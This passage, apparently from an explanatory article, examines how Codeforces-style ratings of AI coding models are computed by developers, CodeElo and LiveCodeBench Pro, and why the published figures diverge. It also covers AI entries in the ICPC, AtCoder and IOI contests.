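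NVIDIA's results support that finding. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) rates its model on 40 Division 1 and Division 2 rounds from the same seven months as the 51 rounds used for its 14-billion-parameter predecessor. Eleven of those 51 were from Divisions 3 and 4, and leaving them out would raise the older model's average by about 70 points. The newer model could also run Python code during the test, so only part of any difference between the two published ratings reflects better training.

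The choice of division also appears to explain why DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, has two ratings, 2029 and 1530. They come from different tests, although *When Elo Lies* says that DeepSeek revised the same version's rating from 2029 to 1530. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 2029 comes from ten Division 2 contests. The 1530 appears in the model card for R1-0528, an updated version of the model, and NVIDIA's hosted copy of the card labels that row "Codeforces-Div1".

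Other settings may have changed too. The later test let R1 write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, about twice as many as before, but the higher limit should have helped it. So most of the 499-point difference probably comes from the contests.

In the same row, R1-0528 has a rating of 1930, a gain of 400 points on the Division 1 test. Comparing that rating with the original 2029 would wrongly suggest that the update had made the model worse at programming.

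## Measuring again: CodeElo, LiveCodeBench Pro and live contests

Ratings from developers' own tests are hard to compare, so in 2025 two groups of researchers each ran models from many developers through the same test. AI systems have also begun to enter live contests alongside humans, so their results there don't have to be simulated.

### CodeElo and the Codeforces judge

The hidden tests are the hardest part of a Codeforces contest for outsiders to copy, so Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, had a bot submit each model's programs to Codeforces itself and read the verdicts. The site's judge can also check problems with several valid answers, which made up 30 of the 100 problems they sampled. It runs the models' programs on the same machines as everyone else's, so the time limits are equally strict.

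CodeElo, the benchmark by Quan and colleagues, covers 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024. They left out Division 1 because most models struggled with even its easiest problems. Each model had eight attempts per problem. They calculated a performance rating for each contest from the model's place in the standings, then averaged these ratings. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 1578, ahead of 89% of human contestants. QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba, where Quan and colleagues also work, reached 1261. All the other models fell in the lowest quarter of the human range.

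Most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from contest to contest. Averaging over 54 contests reduces this to about 50, but that figure only covers random variation, and the choice of divisions affects the rating more. o1-mini was rated 1906 in Division 3, 1541 in Division 2 and 1197 in combined rounds. Its overall rating is close to its Division 2 rating because 33 of the 54 contests were in Division 2. Its rating in combined rounds is almost 400 points below its overall rating.

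Quan and colleagues argue that their average has the same expected value as an official Codeforces rating, with less noise. They assume that a model's results in all contests follow one distribution, which o1-mini's results by division contradict. They also overestimate the noise in the official rating. They describe it as moving halfway towards each new result, and conclude that its variance approaches that of a single contest. If V is the long-run variance of the rating and σ² is the variance of a single result, then V = V/4 + σ²/4, so V is only a third of σ². With a standard deviation of 400 points per contest, the official rating would fluctuate by about 230. That is still much more than the 50 for their average, so they are right that averaging is steadier.

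CodeElo assumes that a model makes all its submissions within the first minute, so the model loses points for failed attempts but none for time. This raises the ratings. Quan and colleagues think the limit of eight attempts lowers the ratings slightly, but they measured neither effect.

The method is also hard to repeat. According to *InteractBench*, Codeforces prohibits automated submissions and limits how often people can submit. Quan and colleagues did not release their submission tool and said they would ask Codeforces for permission first.

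By 2026, models had also become too strong for the contests CodeElo uses. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the best models now do so well in Division 2 that their CodeElo ratings may be statistical outliers. The paper uses its own test of 53 Division 2 problems, on which Gemini 3 Pro got a rating of 2397. It assumes instant submission and says that the resulting ratings may not be comparable with those of humans.

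### LiveCodeBench Pro's fitted rating

Zheng and colleagues' LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems by April 2025. They call problems rated up to 2000 easy, those rated above 2000 and up to 3000 medium, and those rated above 3000 hard. They give each model one attempt per problem, then fit a rating to the results.

Write d_i for the rating of problem i, y_i for the result (1 if the model solved it, 0 if not) and r for the model's unknown rating. The chance of solving problem i is

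`π_i(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d_i − r)/400))`

and the model's rating is the value of r that makes this expression largest:

`Σ_i [ y_i ln π_i(r) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i(r)) ] − (r − μ0)² / (2σ0²)`

The sum measures how well a rating of r explains the results. The last term is a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before the test that ratings follow a bell curve with centre μ0 and width σ0. It pulls the estimate towards μ0. Zheng and colleagues do not give the values of μ0 or σ0.

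Without the prior, the best r makes the expected number of solved problems equal the actual number. So two models that attempt the same problems and solve the same number of them get the same rating, whichever ones they solve. Zheng and colleagues write that a model gets a higher rating for solving harder problems even if the pass rates are identical, but that is true only if the models attempt different problems.

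| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |

The percentages for easy and medium problems are all consistent with 71 problems in each tier. For example, o4-mini-high would have solved 59 easy and 38 medium problems. The table therefore seems to be based on 142 easy and medium problems plus an unstated number of hard ones, for a total far below 584.

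On the same count, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68 problems and o3-mini 67. The formula would give them almost the same rating, but the published ratings are 215 points apart. In a separate breakdown by division, Gemini's ratings range from 1402 to 1838, all below its overall rating of 1992. Either the ratings and the percentages come from different problems, or there is a mistake. Zheng and colleagues say they calculate ratings on the Codeforces problems only, which may partly explain the discrepancies.

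### What the zero on hard problems means

The 0% on hard problems is what o4-mini-high's rating of 2116 would lead you to expect, since a person with that rating has only about a 1 in 290 chance of solving a problem rated 3100. Zheng and colleagues instead treat it as a sign of how far models are behind expert humans.

Whether the zero rules out a much stronger model depends on how many hard problems there were, and that number is missing. If they were all rated 3100, a contestant rated 2700 would solve one in eleven of them. The chance of solving none would then be about 0.1% with 71 problems and 39% with ten.

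More attempts did not help on the hard problems. Three versions of o4-mini still solved none of them with up to ten attempts each (three for o4-mini-high). OpenAI's table for o3 does include a few solved problems rated above 3000, but o3 had far more samples to choose from.

A team of medal-winning programmers examined 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from humans of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors than the humans in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation. It also had 45 more submissions that failed the examples in the problem statement.

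This comparison shows what kinds of mistakes o3-mini makes, but not how often it makes them. Both groups contain 125 failures, so if one kind of error is rarer in one group, others have to be more common. Unlike the humans, o3-mini could not run its code, which probably explains many of its failures on the examples.

A single rating also hides large differences between topics. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level in combinatorics and dynamic programming, but only at about 1500 on interactive problems, which OpenAI avoided in its test of o3.

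### The 600-point gap for o4-mini

OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points above the 2116 that Zheng and colleagues measured for o4-mini-high. OpenAI's version could use a terminal and had several attempts per problem. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts per problem at medium reasoning effort, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. That is still 385 points below OpenAI's figure. They attribute most of this difference to the terminal, which lets a model compile its code, run the examples and compare its answers with those of a slow but simple program.

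That is plausible, because o4-mini-high produced an unusual number of programs that did not compile when it had no terminal. But Zheng and colleagues report no run with a terminal, so the 385-point gap also includes the effects of every other difference between the two tests.

Reasoning effort could make a large difference. With a single attempt, o4-mini-high was rated 323 points above the medium version. If OpenAI tested o4-mini at high effort, the comparison should start from o4-mini-high with ten attempts, which Zheng and colleagues could not afford to run.

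OpenAI may also have ranked o4-mini's samples before submitting any, as it did for o3. If so, ten unranked attempts are not equivalent to OpenAI's procedure.

Timing also affects the rating, and Zheng and colleagues themselves estimate that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300 points. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI gave o4-mini the median human scores, as it did for o3. The choice of contests could add to the gap, since o4-mini-high did worse on the newest rounds.

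At least one difference has the opposite effect, because LiveCodeBench Pro's rating for ten attempts doesn't penalize failed attempts, while a contest score does. Measuring the effect of the terminal would require running the same model on the same problems with and without a terminal, keeping the effort and number of attempts the same.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

The 2025 results are far out of date. In early 2026, the news site The Decoder reported LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. Google has also announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*).

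Open-weight models have also improved. In NVIDIA's tests for *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with one sample per problem. Such percentages depend on which problems a developer includes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, reports results only for the easy and medium tiers.

Leaving out the hard problems also makes a fitted rating less reliable for a strong model. If a model solves everything, a higher r always fits the results better, and only the prior stops the estimate from rising without limit. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, all rated 2500, and the prior is centred on 3100. If the model fails one problem, its estimated rating is about 3220 with a prior width of 200 and 3290 with a width of 1000. If it solves all 100, the same two priors give about 3310 and 3690, a gap of 380 points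 instead of 70.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) publishes the prior used in its rating estimates, so readers can check its influence. The prior has a width of 500 and is centred on 3100, chosen to be near Gemini 3.1 Pro's published rating. In the system tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions, compares them in pairs and improves them over several rounds, using about 285 model calls per problem. The system solved 96% of 73 Codeforces problems, for a rating of 3256, compared with 2851 for single samples.

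The three failures keep the prior from having much effect on the 3256 rating, but it does affect the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 3049 to 3655. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval by refitting the rating to a thousand random draws of 73 problems from the set, with repeats allowed. About 4.7% of such draws contain none of the three failed problems. The top 2.5% of ratings therefore come almost entirely from draws with a perfect score, where the prior limits how high the rating can go.

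### Entering contests live

In a live contest, nobody has published a solution yet and the organisers have already chosen the problems. The system's submission times are also real, so the developer doesn't have to assume them.

The 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the university contest, gave three-person teams five hours to solve twelve problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all twelve, which would have won the contest, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level. GPT-5 solved eleven of OpenAI's twelve, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's time for each failed submission on a problem it goes on to solve. Time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, so failed submissions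 matter less there than on Codeforces.

Developers also award medals to models that attempt the problems after the contest. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists gold medals for Seed 2.0 Pro in five ICPC contests from late 2025, including the World Finals. The model generated eight solutions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any was correct. It had no tools, but it had no contest clock either, so these medals are closer to a simulated Codeforces rating than to OpenAI's result.

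AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invited an OpenAI system to an exhibition match at its World Tour Finals in July 2026. OpenAI sponsored the event. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) announced the match in advance and lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total. The system solved all five. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E.

The system had no internet access, but it used extra computation during the contest. According to The Decoder, it normally solved whole past contests in under an hour. This time, it made several failed attempts at problems D and E and needed about three hours to solve D. A simulation that assumed instant submission would have missed these delays.

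AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, where no perfect answer is known and programs compete for the best score. In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic final. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won clearly a year later, on a problem chosen to favour humans. Sakana AI, another developer, took first place against 804 humans in a regular four-hour heuristic contest.

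NVIDIA ran a system during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, no internet access and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. But it was not an official entry and the IOI did not supervise the run, so the result depends on NVIDIA's account.

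It was also a single run. NVIDIA later repeated the contest five times with a simpler version of the system and got scores from 495.0 to 545.8. At least one of these was below the best human score, so the system was probably better than the top contestant on these problems, but not by enough to guarantee a win.

Entering a live contest doesn't remove the effect of sampling and selection. For each IOI problem, NVIDIA's system generated up to 1,800 programs and submitted 50, in five rounds of ten. After each round, it used the judge's scores to improve its next programs. This suits the IOI's scoring, which can combine the best parts of different submissions (*Beyond the Verdict*, 2026). On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system scored 304 with one sample per problem and 502 after five rounds. The gold medal threshold was 438.3, so the system reached it only with repeated sampling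 and feedback.

A live win also doesn't translate into a Codeforces rating. These finals had between five and twelve problems each, and a system that finishes first has no finite performance rating.

The contest rules also did not limit computing power. NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs at a time, which over ten hours comes to at most 7,600 GPU-hours, or nearly 1,300 per problem. NVIDIA says that its system and the human contestants did not have equal resources. LiveCodeBench Pro lists the average cost per problem next to each rating, and for o4-mini-high it was about ten cents.
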